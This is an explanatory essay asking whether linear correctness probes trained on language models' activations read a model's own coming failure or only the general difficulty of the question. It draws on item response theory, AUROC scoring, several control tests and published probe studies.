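# Do correctness probes read a model's own coming failure or the difficulty of the task?

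## Correctness probes and the three things they could be reading

A correctness probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on a language model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text) to predict whether the model's answer is or will be correct. Training changes only the probe, not the language model. A reliable probe would let a system pass a question to a stronger model, or decline to answer it, before generating a long chain of reasoning. It would also be relevant to whether language models carry information about their own coming errors that an outside observer lacks.

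Suppose a model is given a problem that one in twenty students solved in the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), a series of school contests. Before the model writes anything, a probe uses its activations at the end of the question to estimate an 8% chance of a correct answer. The model then fails, as do nine of the ten other models that try the problem. This example is invented, but many real cases are like it. The prediction was right, but the probe may have detected something about this model's coming error or only recognised a kind of problem that nearly everyone gets wrong. An experienced teacher could have recognised that kind of problem by reading the question.

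More successful predictions of the same kind would not settle the matter, because models tend to fail on the same questions. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, compared three open-weight models of seven to nine billion parameters and found that pairs of them were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. Some of that agreement is expected by chance, since two models that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of questions even if their errors were independent. Still, a probe that has only learned which questions are hard will predict the correctness of any one of these models fairly well.

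This doubt predates most research on probes. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned models to predict "P(IK)", the probability that "I know" the answer, using 30 sampled answers per question as the training signal. They noted that a model might instead be learning "how hard is this question in general?" On trivia questions that only one of two similar models answered correctly, each model gave a higher P(IK) to the questions it got right, but only by about six percentage points.

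### How a probe is built

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. After each layer, it has one vector for every token, usually a few thousand numbers long. These vectors are called the residual stream. To build a probe, researchers choose one of these vectors and find a direction in it that correlates with success.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) describe a typical procedure in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*. To create the labels, they have the model answer each problem several times and use a program to check each final answer against the known solution. The share of correct attempts estimates the model's success rate on that problem under fixed sampling settings. They use 50 attempts per problem for small Qwen models, but only five for the larger GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. If the true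 success rate is 0.5, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.07 with 50 attempts and about 0.22 with five, so part of a probe's prediction error comes from noise in the labels. They also use pass/fail labels, such as whether the most frequent of five answers is correct.

As inputs to the probe, Lugoloobi and colleagues record the activation vector *h* at every layer and at each of the last few token positions of the prompt. Those positions hold the fixed markers that separate the user's question from the model's reply. The model has by then processed the whole question but produced none of its answer, so this is a pre-generation probe. Other probes use activations from partway through the reasoning or after the answer, and this difference is important below.

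For each combination of layer and position, the researchers then fit a vector of weights *w*, so that the weighted sum *w·h* predicts the label. Where the label is a success rate *s*, they use ridge regression, which picks the weights that minimise

Σ (s − w·h)² + α‖w‖²

with the sum running over the training problems. Where the label is pass or fail, they use logistic regression, which passes *w·h* through an S-shaped function to give a probability between 0 and 1 and carries the same kind of penalty on large weights. The penalty, whose strength is α, is no mere refinement. The AMC training set in this study has 640 problems, fewer than the number of weights, and an unrestrained linear probe with more weights than examples can usually fit any labels at all, random ones included.

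Finally, the researchers choose the layer, position and penalty on a separate set of validation problems, then score the winning probe once on test problems they didn't use for training or selection. They need this single test because the best of a few hundred candidate probes will look good on the validation problems partly by chance. The test problems also have to be new, because a probe could score well on fresh attempts at the training problems by matching each problem to its earlier outcome.

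Details vary between studies. Ashuach and colleagues fit logistic regressions to the activations at the question's last token in every fifth layer, and average the results over layers instead of picking the best layer. None of these choices determines what the fitted direction represents. Training only requires the direction to correlate with success on the training problems, and a direction that encodes general difficulty does.

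### Two ways to score a probe

For pass/fail labels, the usual measure of a probe is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Suppose three successes have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two failures have scores of 0.5 and 0.2. The success has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

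AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. A high value does not mean that the probabilities are accurate. However, a probe cannot get a high AUROC just by always predicting the more common outcome. If a model solves 92% of its problems, a probe that always predicts success is right 92% of the time, but its AUROC is 0.5.

For success rates, researchers more often report the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings. Suppose a model's success rates on four problems are 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the probe predicts 0.7, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. The probe has swapped the top two problems but ordered the rest correctly, so the correlation is 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give a value near 0.

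### Shared difficulty, model-specific failure and chance

Educational testing has long had to separate the difficulty of a question from the ability of the person who answers it. Its standard tool, item response theory (IRT), estimates both together from a table of right and wrong answers. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = sigmoid(a(θ − b)), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

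Here θ is the solver's ability and b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. When the two are equal, the solver has a 50% chance of success. The question's discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. If the solver's ability is two units above the question's difficulty, the formula gives an 88% chance when a is 1 and 98% when a is 2.

The formula can be applied to language models as well as people. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fitted its simplest form, in which a is always 1, to the results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six benchmarks.

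This form leaves no room for a solver with peculiar weaknesses. Two models of equal ability must have equal chances on every question. To let them differ, one can add a term for each pairing of a model M with a question q:

logit p(M,q) = θ(M) − b(q) + δ(M,q)

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and is the inverse of the sigmoid. The term b(q) is shared difficulty, which is common to many solvers. The term δ(M,q) is how much better or worse this model does on this question than its ability and the shared difficulty would predict. Model-specific failure here means a clearly negative δ. If two models have θ = 1 and a problem has b = 1, both have a 50% chance when δ is 0. If δ is −2 for one model and +1 for the other, their chances are 12% and 73%.

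The split between b and δ depends on the convention that δ averages to zero over the models on each question and over the questions for each model. Without this convention, any amount of difficulty could move from one term to the other. "Model-specific" therefore always means specific relative to some panel of solvers. The convention also makes δ a remainder that includes whatever the simpler formula gets wrong, such as differences in discrimination between questions.

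Each attempt succeeds with probability p(M,q), but that probability does not determine the result of any one attempt. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. A failure on a problem that the same model sometimes solves is an attempt-level failure. Attempts at the same problem are identical until the model picks the first token. Once the model has written part of a solution, its chance of finishing correctly may have moved above or below p(M,q), and a probe that takes activations at that stage could in principle detect the change.

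So a probe that predicts failure could be reading a large b, a negative δ, or an attempt that has started to go wrong. In the AMC example, the probe ran before the attempt began, so only the first two are possible.

Probes that read activations after the answer are harder to interpret, because correctness tends to correlate with the model's own judgement of its answer. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, collected right and wrong answers to the same questions from four models and asked each model whether its answer was correct. When the model's judgement was wrong, directions fitted to contrast correct with incorrect answers often ranked wrong answers that the model judged correct above right answers that it judged incorrect. This shows that correctness labels can produce a probe for self-judgement, though not how common such disagreements are,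 because Lu kept only cases in which the model judged with high confidence.

### Difficult for whom?

The value of b depends on whose answers go into the fit. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024), a collection of problems with numerical difficulty scores, used the share of students who solved each problem for the AMC but the results of thousands of language models for a set of school-level word problems. Both scores are called "difficulty", but they might not agree on the same problems.

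There are signs that difficulty fitted to students' results would differ from difficulty fitted to language models' results. Kordi and colleagues compared model-based difficulty with measures that people use, such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps, and found mostly weak correlations. The number of steps had a Spearman correlation of 0.49 with model-based difficulty on one mathematics benchmark and −0.08 on another. However, these measures are only proxies for students' results. A grade level does not record how many students got a question right, so the comparison does not show how large the difference would be.

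Among language models, the idea of a common difficulty has better support. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports that estimates of b fitted to twelve models remained stable when each model was left out in turn. This is a mild test, since each refit keeps eleven of the twelve models' records. Kordi and colleagues ran a harder test on models from the Qwen3 family, which had not been used in the fit, and found that accuracy fell consistently from the easiest group of questions to the hardest.

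The claim that a probe "goes beyond difficulty" means different things depending on whether b comes from people or from models. Counting, for example, is easy for people but can be hard for language models. If b comes from people, a counting question looks easy, and every model's failures on it end up in δ, where they look specific to each model. If b comes from models, the same failures count as shared difficulty. A probe could therefore beat human difficulty ratings by a wide margin without detecting anything particular to the model it was trained on.

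### What four tests hold fixed

Researchers have used four kinds of test to distinguish these readings. Each compares successes with failures while holding something constant, but a probe can still score well by using anything the test doesn't hold constant.

| Test | What the researcher does | What it holds fixed | What can still produce a good score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control for human ratings | Checks whether the probe predicts success better than difficulty estimated from people | b as fitted to people | Difficulty that only language models share; δ; the course of the attempt, if the probe acts after it has begun |
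| External probe | Predicts the same model's correctness from another model's activations and compares the two probes | The questions and the labels, and with them whatever the other model's activations reveal about b | For the model's own probe to win: the part of δ, or of the attempt, that only its own activations reveal |
| Difficulty matching | Compares successes and failures only among problems of similar difficulty | b, approximately | Differences in b within each group; δ; the course of the attempt |
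| Same-problem comparison | Compares successful and failed attempts by one model at one problem | θ, b and δ, and so p itself | The course of the attempt only |

Ashuach and colleagues distinguish a self-probe, which predicts a model's correctness from that model's own activations, from an external probe, which predicts it from the activations of a different model that has processed the same question. If the two do equally well, the information was available from outside the model, but it need not all be shared difficulty. Two models with similar training data may have similar blind spots, in which case the activations of one will carry some information about the δ of the other. Ashuach and colleagues therefore also score both probes on the disagreement subset, the questions that only one of the two models answers correctly. On these questions, the other model's success or failure is no longer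 a useful stand-in for that of the model being predicted.

Matching questions by difficulty doesn't remove the differences in difficulty within each group. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports probe accuracy separately for easy and hard questions, but a probe can still gain by telling the hard questions from the very hard ones. A finer method is to include a difficulty measure in the baseline and test what the probe adds. This can change the size of a result considerably. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a test without difficulty in its baseline gave about three times the increase of a test that included it. The result also depends on whose difficulty the researcher matches on. Matching on other solvers' results holds b roughly constant and lets δ vary, whereas matching on the model's own success rate holds p constant,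 which removes δ along with b.

The same-problem comparison does this completely, and it is the easiest of the four to misread. The model and the question are the same for every attempt, so θ, b and δ are too. A pre-generation probe's score depends only on the question, so every attempt at that problem gets the same score. Each pair of a success and a failure is then a tie, which counts as half, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. This would be true even of a probe that gave the exact value of p. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, states this as a general result for any score that depends on the question alone.

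Suppose two problems have the same shared difficulty, equal to the model's ability. The model has δ = −2 on one and solves it 12% of the time; it has δ = +2 on the other and solves it 88% of the time. A probe outputs the correct probability for each problem. Over a large and equal number of attempts at each, its pooled AUROC, which compares attempts at different problems as well as attempts at the same one, is 0.88. Its within-problem AUROC, which compares only attempts at the same problem, is 0.5. Because the problems have the same shared difficulty, the pooled result comes entirely from model-specific differences between them, which the within-problem AUROC does not measure.

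Chance performance in a same-problem comparison is therefore not evidence that a probe lacks model-specific content. A pre-generation probe can only perform at chance in this comparison. The comparison is informative when the probe uses activations from the attempt itself, but it then tests only whether the probe can tell a good attempt from a bad one. It also requires problems that the model sometimes solves and sometimes misses, which can be scarce. In one experiment in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, only 74 of 1,164 questions had both a correct and an incorrect answer. These yielded 102 pairs, and the probe ranked the correct answer higher in 57% of them (interval 46% to 67%).

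## The case that probes read a model's own coming failure

Some researchers hold that a language model's activations contain an estimate of its own chance of success, and that a correctness probe recovers it. Lugoloobi and colleagues write that models "internally encode estimates of their own success", and that these estimates differ systematically from human judgements of difficulty. Supporters point to probes that work before the model has written anything and keep working on unfamiliar datasets. These probes can also outperform predictors that see only the question, and their scores agree with the model's behaviour when it declines to answer. Each of these findings rules out some simpler explanation, but shared difficulty is harder to rule out because a probe that detected it could produce much the same results.

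### A direction fitted to trivia questions

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case in *No Answer Needed*. They tested six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each question, they recorded the residual stream at the last token before the answer, had the model answer with its most likely tokens, and marked the answer right or wrong.

Their probe is simpler than a regression. They averaged the activations for the questions that the model got right (μ_true) and for those it got wrong (μ_false). The difference between the averages, w = μ_true − μ_false, is what they call the correctness direction. A new question with activation *h* gets the score

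score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint of the two averages. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with an average of (3, 1) for successes and (1, 1) for failures. Then w is (2, 0), μ is (2, 1), and a question with activation (2.5, 4) scores 0.5. Its second number has no effect, because successes and failures have the same average there.

To choose a layer to probe, the researchers set aside 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a large collection of general-knowledge questions. Probes on early layers predicted success poorly, and performance levelled off around the middle of the network. The best layer was close to halfway in three of the smaller models, but it was layer 76 of 80 in the largest, Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers conclude that self-assessment emerges partway through the computation. However, any property that depends on understanding the question, including its general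 difficulty, would probably show the same pattern.

The AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.83 on trivia questions not used for fitting. Fitting on 2,560 questions gave about the same performance as fitting on the full training set of 48,540.

Similar probes work on programming tasks. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) predicted whether a four-billion-parameter Qwen model's first attempt at each of 444 tasks would pass the task's tests, with an AUROC of 0.88.

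These probes use activations from before the first output token, so their predictions cannot depend on a finished answer or on hesitation in the model's text. Those activations depend only on the prompt and the model's weights. Because weights differ between models, the activations could contain information specific to this model. They could equally contain whatever a good reader would infer about how hard the question is.

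### Transfer to other subjects

A probe might do well on trivia by learning, for example, that the model usually gets questions about opera wrong. To test for such shortcuts, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues applied the direction they had fitted on trivia to other datasets without refitting it. Three cover facts: the birth years of notable people, the countries that cities belong to, and the winners of Olympic events. The other two are simple arithmetic and GSM8K, a set of multi-step, school-level word problems.

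They compared the direction with two kinds of baseline. The first, which they call an assessor, is a classifier that learns to predict the model's success on trivia from a text embedding, a list of numbers that a separate OpenAI model computes from the question. They tried both logistic regression and XGBoost, a more flexible method that combines many decision trees. For the second, verbalised confidence, they asked the model to give the likelihood that it would answer correctly as a percentage. Each cell below gives the AUROC of the trivia direction, then that of the best baseline.

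| Model | Trivia | People | Cities | Arithmetic | Medals | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 / 0.90 | 0.72 / 0.63 | 0.73 / 0.66 | 0.86 / 0.62 | 0.68 / 0.62 | 0.53 / 0.56 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.83 / 0.85 | 0.71 / 0.59 | 0.88 / 0.69 | 0.84 / 0.91 | 0.77 / 0.67 | 0.50 / 0.60 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.76 / 0.85 | 0.80 / 0.72 | 0.84 / 0.76 | 0.84 / 0.52 | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.60 / 0.58 |
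| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.74 / 0.83 | 0.83 / 0.71 | 0.88 / 0.66 | 0.85 / 0.50 | 0.64 / 0.60 | 0.55 / 0.58 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 / 0.90 | 0.76 / 0.67 | 0.88 / 0.71 | 0.78 / 0.62 | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.58 / 0.56 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.73 / 0.85 | 0.68 / 0.62 | 0.84 / 0.68 | 0.84 / 0.50 | 0.67 / 0.63 | 0.58 / 0.60 |

The direction beat every baseline in 22 of 24 comparisons on questions about people, cities, arithmetic and medals. Its lead was 6 to 12 points on people and 7 to 22 on cities. (The paper's text gives 10 to 22 and 5 to 18, which does not match its results table.) A probe that had only learned quirks of the trivia questions would not transfer this well.

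But shared difficulty transfers too. Among the birth years that Mistral 7B got right, Charles Darwin's and Albert Einstein's had some of the highest scores. The model's activations may indicate that it has stored these dates, or only that the people are famous, which would predict success for most models and most people.

Language models do have similar information about fame. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compared an entity's Wikipedia page views with the probability a model assigns to the entity's name. The two were positively correlated in all 22 models tested, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.70. But fame does not help every model equally. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), DeepSeek V3.2 recalled 35% of the facts about the least popular entities and 47% about the most popular, while Llama 4 Scout recalled about 9% at every level of popularity.

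A probe's signal of mathematical difficulty can also carry over between datasets. *Is Discrete Difficulty Sufficient?* (2026) used a probe to predict the entropy of a model's answers, a measure of how widely they vary. The predicted entropy rose with the official difficulty levels of one benchmark and was higher still on competition problems that people generally consider harder. The paper interprets this as a general signal of "the absolute difficulty of problems". *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) trained a probe to recover human difficulty annotations from a model's internals.

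A probe would transfer from trivia to birth years whether it detected which facts this model has stored or which facts are widely known.

### Where transfer fails

On GSM8K, the trivia direction performed close to chance, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.60. But the activations did contain useful information. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that a direction fitted to GSM8K itself classified its questions with 65% to 67% accuracy, compared with about 50% for the trivia direction. They suggest that the models represent factual and mathematical correctness differently.

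Kadavath and colleagues had already found weak transfer of this kind. When they trained a 52-billion-parameter model to predict its own success using only trivia questions, its predictions had an AUROC of 0.62 on GSM8K. Adding three more kinds of task to the training data, but not GSM8K, raised this to 0.75.

The GSM8K result fits neither reading well. The trivia direction should have worked on word problems if it encoded either difficulty of every kind or a general estimate of the model's own competence. The test was also unusual for current models, because the example answers in the prompt were bare numbers with no working, and the six models solved only 11% to 44% of the problems.

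A direction fitted to one factual dataset may not transfer to another either. When the researchers fitted a separate direction to each dataset, the directions from the smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to one another, with people and cities among the few exceptions. They conclude that some directions capture cues particular to a dataset. The trivia direction transferred best, probably because trivia questions are so varied.

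Transfer also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained probes on each of three factual datasets and tested them on the other two. For a Llama model, the probes' average margin over always guessing the more common outcome fell only from 18.9 to 15.2 percentage points under transfer. For Gemma and Qwen models, the margin became negative.

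A direction can rank questions well and still have a negative margin, because accuracy also depends on the cut-off between predicted success and failure. In Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' results for Ministral 8B, the trivia direction had an AUROC of 0.84 on cities, but its accuracy there was 50% with the cut-off chosen on trivia. To act on the scores, a user would need some labelled examples from the new subject to set the cut-off, even where the ranking carried over.

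### What the outside observer was allowed to use

Supporters also argue that the activations contain information that the question's text does not. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues say that their comparison with text embeddings "confirms" this. But when the probe and the assessor, an XGBoost model using the embeddings, were both trained and tested on trivia questions, the assessor did better for all six models. The probe did better only when both had to predict success on a new subject.

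The researchers attribute this to the assessors learning superficial associations that broke down on new subjects. That may be right, but the probe differs from the assessors in method as well as input, and a difference of two averages is much less able to pick up such associations. Method seems to matter even among the assessors, since XGBoost did better than logistic regression on trivia, yet worse on people, cities and medals, for all six models. A fairer test would compute a difference of averages from the text embeddings too.

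A weak baseline can rule out little, as the arithmetic questions show. They range from adding single digits to multiplying three-digit numbers, and anyone can see from the text which are harder. Yet the assessors' AUROCs on these questions were between 0.34 and 0.53, because they had been trained on trivia and had not learned to use that information.

Even a classifier trained on the right subject may miss signs of difficulty that a better method would find in the question. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) predicted question difficulty from plain-language hypotheses about what makes a question hard. On GSM8K, adding these hypotheses to two text-embedding baselines explained a further 18 and 19 percentage points of the variation in difficulty. The gain over RoBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned for the task, was still 11 points.

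A probe's apparent advantage can depend on the baseline it is compared with. In one test in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a probe that acted 48 tokens into the reasoning had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.52 for surface features of the text. But a stronger reader of the same text predicted success across questions about as well as the probe did.

Di Cicco's control for the programming tasks is narrower. Prompt length alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.66. After Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the activations, the probe still scored 0.84, so it was not just measuring length. But the tasks came from easy, medium and hard tiers, and part of the probe's score could have come from telling the tiers apart.

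On trivia, the models' verbalised confidence, stated as a percentage, had AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.64, so the probe recovered information that the models did not report when asked. That information could still be about general difficulty. On two other datasets, Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence did clearly better than the probe, with AUROCs of 0.91 against 0.84 on arithmetic and 0.60 against 0.50 on GSM8K.

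A much stronger outside observer is another language model, which Ashuach and colleagues use in their external probes.

### Estimating the value of the first hidden state

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Already Knows*, treat a model's generation of an answer as a Markov chain, a sequence of states in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each state consists of the model's hidden representations so far and its latest token. The initial state, s₀, depends only on the question.

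Every state has a value, which is the expected quality of the finished answer from that point:

V(sₜ) = γ·E[V(sₜ₊₁)] before the end, and V(sₜ) = the reward for the answer at the end

Here E is an average over the tokens the model might pick next, and γ is a discount factor. If γ is 1 and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, V(s₀) is the model's success rate on the question, p(M,q). For example, if the model moves from s₀ to a state with value 0.9 on 60% of attempts and to a state with value 0.2 on the rest, V(s₀) is 0.62. With γ below 1, questions with longer answers would get lower values.

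The researchers trained a small two-layer network to estimate this value from the model's last layer. They generated answers to the training questions, then adjusted the network so that its estimate at each token moved towards the discounted estimate at the next, and its estimate at the final token moved towards the reward. Over many updates, the outcome comes to influence the estimates at earlier tokens, back to the initial state. The network needs only s₀ to assess a new question, so the model does not have to generate anything.

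They tested the method mainly on two models that accept images as well as text, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. They called a question easy for a model if it answered correctly on all three attempts, and hard otherwise. The AUROCs were 0.93 and 0.92 on ScienceQA, a set of science questions, but only 0.67 and 0.68 on GSM8K. For Qwen on ScienceQA, the strongest baseline, which measured agreement between ten sampled answers, scored 0.78. The network also transferred from ScienceQA to MMBench, another set of questions with images, with an AUROC of 0.89.

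Zhu and colleagues describe this quantity as difficulty "as perceived by" the model, but their validation could not distinguish it from difficulty shared across models. Although the labels come from that model, a question that nearly every model misses gets the same label as one that only this model misses, and the researchers did not use other solvers' results to separate the two.

The baseline closest to a measure of shared difficulty had another language model rank the questions by difficulty. Its AUROCs ranged from 0.38 to 0.68, and it matched the network on GSM8K for InternVL3. Its poor results elsewhere are weak evidence about how well shared difficulty could predict success, because the baseline was not trained on the target model's successes and failures.

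When the researchers applied a network trained on Qwen2.5-7B to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, its AUROC fell to between 0.47 and 0.50. This drop does not establish that the network reads a model-specific signal. Two models can represent the same property in different directions, so the weights could fail to transfer even if both models represented only shared difficulty. An external probe avoids this problem because the researcher trains it from scratch on the other model's activations.

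Zhu and colleagues also used the scores to decide which questions to attempt several times. On three datasets, this gave higher accuracy than the baselines with similar or fewer tokens, but a good estimate of shared difficulty might provide the same benefit.

### Known and forgotten facts about the same entity

A film's fame can't explain why a model might recall its director but not its release date. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, therefore looked at individual facts. They wrote prompts about footballers, films, cities and songs that stop just before the answer, such as "The city of birth for the player Youri Djorkaeff is". Gemma 2 2B could recall some facts but not others for 1,865 of their 3,669 entities.

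A linear probe at the prompt's last token separated known from forgotten facts with an AUROC of about 0.90 in both Gemma 2 models tested. In the Pythia family, its AUROC was 0.55 for the 70-million-parameter model and 0.84 to 0.86 for the three larger ones. Adding an unrelated sentence before the prompt lowered the Gemma 2 2B probe's accuracy only from 82% to 79%, but adding other facts about the same entity lowered it to 65%.

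These results make it unlikely that the probe relied on the exact format of the prompt. They do not show that it could distinguish a known fact from a forgotten one about the same entity, because Tamoyan and colleagues did not score such pairs separately. Some kinds of fact may also be harder in general. For example, a footballer's birth date is presumably less widely known than his nationality.

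The category alone also helped predict the outcome. Gemma 2 2B recalled most of the facts about films and cities but failed to recall most of those about footballers and songs. Guessing the more common outcome in each category would be right about 65% of the time, which is a better baseline for the probe's 82% than the paper's random baseline of 51%.

The labels are also a problem, because the researchers called a fact known if more of the correct answer's tokens were among the model's 500 most likely predictions than in the bottom 30% of its vocabulary. A token ranked 400th would count towards "known", although the model would be very unlikely to produce it. The probe therefore separated facts whose answers the model ranked fairly high from facts whose answers it ranked very low, which is easier than separating right answers from wrong ones.

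### Agreement with the model's own behaviour

Some of the models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested replied "I don't know" to certain questions, although the prompt pressed them for a specific answer. The trivia direction consistently gave these questions lower scores than questions the model answered incorrectly. The researchers take this as a sign that the direction also represents confidence.

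This is perhaps the most suggestive evidence for their view, since declining to answer is this particular model's own behaviour. But part of the agreement comes from the method. The researchers counted "I don't know" as an incorrect answer when they fitted the direction, which meant fitting it to separate abstentions from correct answers. The labels didn't require abstentions to score lower than wrong attempts, but if the abstentions were distinctive, they could have pulled the average for failures towards them. Refitting the direction without abstentions would show how much this matters. Models may also abstain mostly on obscure questions, which other models would find hard too.

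An intervention can provide stronger evidence than a correlation. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues cite Ferrando and colleagues, who found directions that distinguish entities a model knows from those it does not. Shifting the activations along these directions made a chat model refuse questions or invent answers. This shows that such information affects whether the model answers, but not how closely the information follows the model's own knowledge rather than the entity's fame.

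Predictions of success also change when the prompt includes helpful information. Kadavath and colleagues asked a model which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and it predicted an 18% chance that it would answer correctly. When they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, the prediction rose to 78%. The topic was equally obscure both times, so the predictor was not just scoring obscurity. But the article contained the answer, so it would have made the question easier for any model that could read it.

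## The case that probes read how hard the question is for anyone

Other researchers start from predictors that have no access to the model's activations. If such a predictor can predict the model's errors as well as the model itself can, the prediction doesn't require information from inside the model. A correctness probe with a similar score may then be recognising hard questions, as the outside predictor does. On this view, the probe's use of activations proves little, because activations also carry signs of the question's difficulty.

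*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) sets a strict standard, under which a process counts as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about the system's internal states than a third party could get from any process using equal or less computation. Suppose a model infers its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks tokens, from text it has generated. This isn't introspection, because anyone could prompt the model and make the same inference. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a weaker standard, from Binder and colleagues, which requires only that a model predict its own outputs better than another, equally informed model can.

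### Models that fail together

An outsider without inside information can predict a model's errors well only if they follow a pattern that others can learn. One such pattern is that models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that pairs of models often agree even when both are wrong, and that more accurate models agree more. On two datasets, this agreement was also higher for models with shared characteristics, but one pair with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

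*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. As a result, a majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. This suggests that something about the question, such as an attractive wrong option, causes different models to make the same mistake.

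However, for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, so "hard for anyone" can only mean that most solvers are less likely to succeed.

### Two large models predicting each other

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model is the best predictor of its own correctness. They had Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, two open-weight models of similar size, write free-form answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects. Another model with access to the answer key marked each response right or wrong. They then fine-tuned each of the two models on about 10,000 of these graded responses to predict its own correctness, and separately to predict the other's. The prompt named the model being judged and asked for "yes" or "no", and the prediction was the probability of "yes". They tested the predictions on about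 3,500 other questions.

In one version, the predictor was given both the question and the response. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness much better than Llama did, with an AUROC of 0.875 against 0.788. But Qwen is also the stronger model, answering 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly compared with Llama's 78.3%. A predictor given the response can answer the question itself and check whether the two answers match, so a stronger model has an advantage that doesn't depend on insight into Llama.

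The version without the response is the fairer test because the predictor, like a pre-generation probe, has no answer to check. The researchers also ran this version on smaller models.

| Model being predicted | Outside model | Response shown | AUROC, own prediction | AUROC, outside prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | Yes | 0.788 | 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | Yes | 0.838 | 0.784 |
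| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | No | 0.747 | 0.753 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | No | 0.763 | 0.732 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | No | 0.728 | 0.703 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B | No | 0.730 | 0.737 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | No | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | No | 0.756 | 0.714 |

Xiao and colleagues emphasise accuracy, which was nearly the same whether a model predicted its own correctness or the other model's. Without the response, Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's predictions about Llama 78.2%. For Qwen's correctness, the figures were 83.1% for Qwen and 82.8% for Llama. Always predicting "yes" would have been about as accurate, so the AUROCs are more informative.

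Without the response, the model's own prediction had the higher AUROC in three of the six comparisons. Qwen2.5-72B's lead of 0.031 in predicting itself may reflect better prediction in general rather than self-knowledge. Averaging over both directions removes this effect, because each model then predicts itself once and the other model once. The average advantage of self-prediction is 0.013 for the two large models, and 0.009 and 0.005 for the smaller pairs. All three are positive, but advantages of this size could easily be noise, since Qwen2.5-7B's prediction of itself appears twice in the table with AUROCs that differ by 0.011.

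The researchers also compared five smaller models as predictors without fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of all five models' correctness, including its own. It predicted Mistral 7B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.844, compared with 0.633 when Mistral predicted its own. In these experiments, the predictor's general ability mattered far more than whether it was predicting itself.

These predictors are fine-tuned language models, not linear probes. Fine-tuning changes how the model processes the question, while a probe can use only what is already in the activations. If signs of general difficulty are easier to learn, a fine-tuned predictor might not use a signal that a probe could pick up. So a tie between fine-tuned predictors does not show that self-probes and external probes would also tie.

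### One predictor trained on eight models' records

If the same questions are hard for different models, the records of other models should help predict whether any one of them will answer correctly. Xiao and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the combined MMLU records of eight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, including the models' responses in the input. They also fine-tuned eight copies, each on the records of one model. The predictor trained on the combined records was better for all eight models. On average, its accuracy was 2.22 percentage points higher (82.9% against 80.7%) and its AUROC was 0.041 higher (0.866 against 0.825). It even predicted Qwen3-8B's correctness better than the copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's records, with an AUROC of 0.867 against 0.835.

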